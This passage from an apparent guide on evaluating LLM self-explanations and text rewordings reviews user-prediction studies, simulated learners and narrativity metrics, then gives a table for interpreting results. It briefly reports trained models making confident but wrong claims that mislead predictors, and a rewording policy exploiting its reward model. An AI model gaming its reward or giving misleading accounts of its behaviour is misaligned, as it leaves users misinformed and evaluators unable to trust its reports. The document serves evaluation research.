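Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that missing comparison. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that two-point gain is about five points, so there may have been no gain. Some participants dropped a correct prediction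 because a detail in the explanation sounded convincing.

The way questions were altered affected accuracy more than the explanations did. Without explanations, accuracy was 36% on questions that reversed an assumption and 82% on those that changed a word such as "all" to "some". A team should choose its questions before testing, or it may pick the ones that make its model look best.

How much explanations help also depends on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to longer outputs in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries, but left much room for improvement for its medical suggestions.

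Training a model to explain itself doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether explanations from two Qwen models helped five other language models predict the Qwen models' behaviour. Before training, the explanations didn't help. Afterwards, they helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper cites a more positive result from another group and suggests that the difference may be due to the tasks used. Settling the question about RLHF would require comparing the same model's explanations before and after training on human preferences, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

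#### Using prediction to test a rewording

A prediction test measures the source and the rewording together. To separate their effects, the team should give some readers the source, others the rewording and a third group neither. If readers of the rewording predict worse than readers of the source, the rewording lost something. If neither group does better than the third, the problem is probably in the source.

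One example is the hospital software that looks up a patient's age in a table but explains its result with the calculation from 1,000 people. Readers of A would expect an older patient with the same test result to get the same 9%, but the software might report 15%. Neither the claim check nor the comprehension questions would reveal this error, because A matches its source exactly.

When a leaflet explains a disease instead of a system, readers have no behaviour to predict, so evaluators have to test them with comprehension questions about new cases.

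### Cheaper substitutes for readers

Recruiting hundreds of patients is slow, so researchers have tried replacing readers with programs. *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (Woo, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested textbook passages that were adapted to what a learner seemed to know. The 50 simulated learners had different vocabularies and misconceptions, and each received both adapted and fixed passages in separate runs.

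| Subject | Correct answers, fixed text | Correct answers, adapted text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 83.4% | 86.5% | 0.026 |
| Chemistry | | 1.9 points higher | 0.104 |
| Biology | | 0.5 points lower | 0.691 |

None of the mixed results is statistically significant after a common correction for multiple tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.017 when there are three subjects.

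More seriously, the simulation assumes much of what it is supposed to test. The simulated learners remember a passage better when it has short sentences and a readability score that suits them, because the researchers programmed them to. The record for each sentence includes its concept but not whether the sentence is true. A false sentence about the right concept would apparently raise a simulated learner's knowledge just as a true one would, so B might teach these learners as well as A. Woo and colleagues haven't calibrated the program against human students, and they present it as a way to screen ideas before trying them in classrooms.

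Language models aren't reliable stand-ins for human readers either. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger AI judge and 30 for the weaker, compared with two points for people. The people saw only a subset of the material, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but on that subset the AI judge's predictions matched the human's only about 60% of the time.

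#### Scoring an explanation as a story

Other substitutes measure only the text. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that people understand an explanation better when it connects its facts like a story instead of listing them. They propose seven automatic metrics for how story-like an explanation is. All seven use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

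One metric is how much the perplexity rises when the sentences are shuffled. In the paper's example about a credit decision, perplexity rose by 52% for a connected explanation and by 40% for a list, whose order matters less. Another metric rewards varied word pairs and penalises high perplexity. The remaining five measure how quickly the text becomes predictable as sentences accumulate, then adjust for features such as the share of verbs or of causal phrases like "as a result".

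Cedro and Martens show why simpler measures fail by writing an empty explanation, full of sentences such as "the outcome is what it is". It matched or beat a real explanation on most measures of word variety and connecting words. But their own metrics may not be safe from the same trick. The formula for the second metric is

(share of distinct word pairs)² / ln(perplexity)

With the paper's figures, the empty text scores 0.94² / ln(17.37), or 0.31. The real explanation scores 0.92² / ln(15.10), which is also 0.31.

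A good story can also add unsupported claims. An explanation from one of the two methods that ranked highest overall suggested that a loan decision might reflect trends in which "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". The feature scores it explained don't support this, so the sentence is an error under the strict definition of meaning preservation.

Cedro and Martens acknowledge that they haven't tested the metrics in a large study with people. For now, a team could use them to notice when a model has started writing disconnected lists, but the scores don't measure accuracy.

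### Reading the results together

No single test can establish whether a rewording model helps its readers, so the team has to consider the results of several tests together. It should also break the results down by how much readers already knew, because an average can hide a group that the new text didn't help.

| Result | What to conclude |
|---|---|
| Higher reward score, but new readers have no preference | The policy has probably learned to exploit the reward model. Go back to an earlier saved copy. |
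| Readers prefer it, but experts find altered claims | The style is hiding errors. Don't release it, however large the preference. |
| Claims intact and readers prefer it, but they don't understand it better | The text is more pleasant to read. That may be worth having, but the team shouldn't call it clearer. |
| Readers feel more confident but answer fewer questions correctly | The text misleads them. Look for missing steps and an overconfident tone. |
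| Readers understand it better but prefer the other version | Use it where understanding matters most, and try to fix the tone or length. |
| Beginners understand it better, but informed readers don't | Offer it to beginners and keep a fuller version for the rest. |
| Claims intact and questions answered well, but predictions about the system are no better than without it | The source may be unfaithful. Correct the source before rewording it again. |
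| No clear difference after 200 comparisons | The test was too small to find a modest advantage. It isn't evidence that the versions are equally good. |
| Claims intact, and intended readers understand it better than the prompted version | Training helped these readers with this kind of explanation. Test again before using it for others. |
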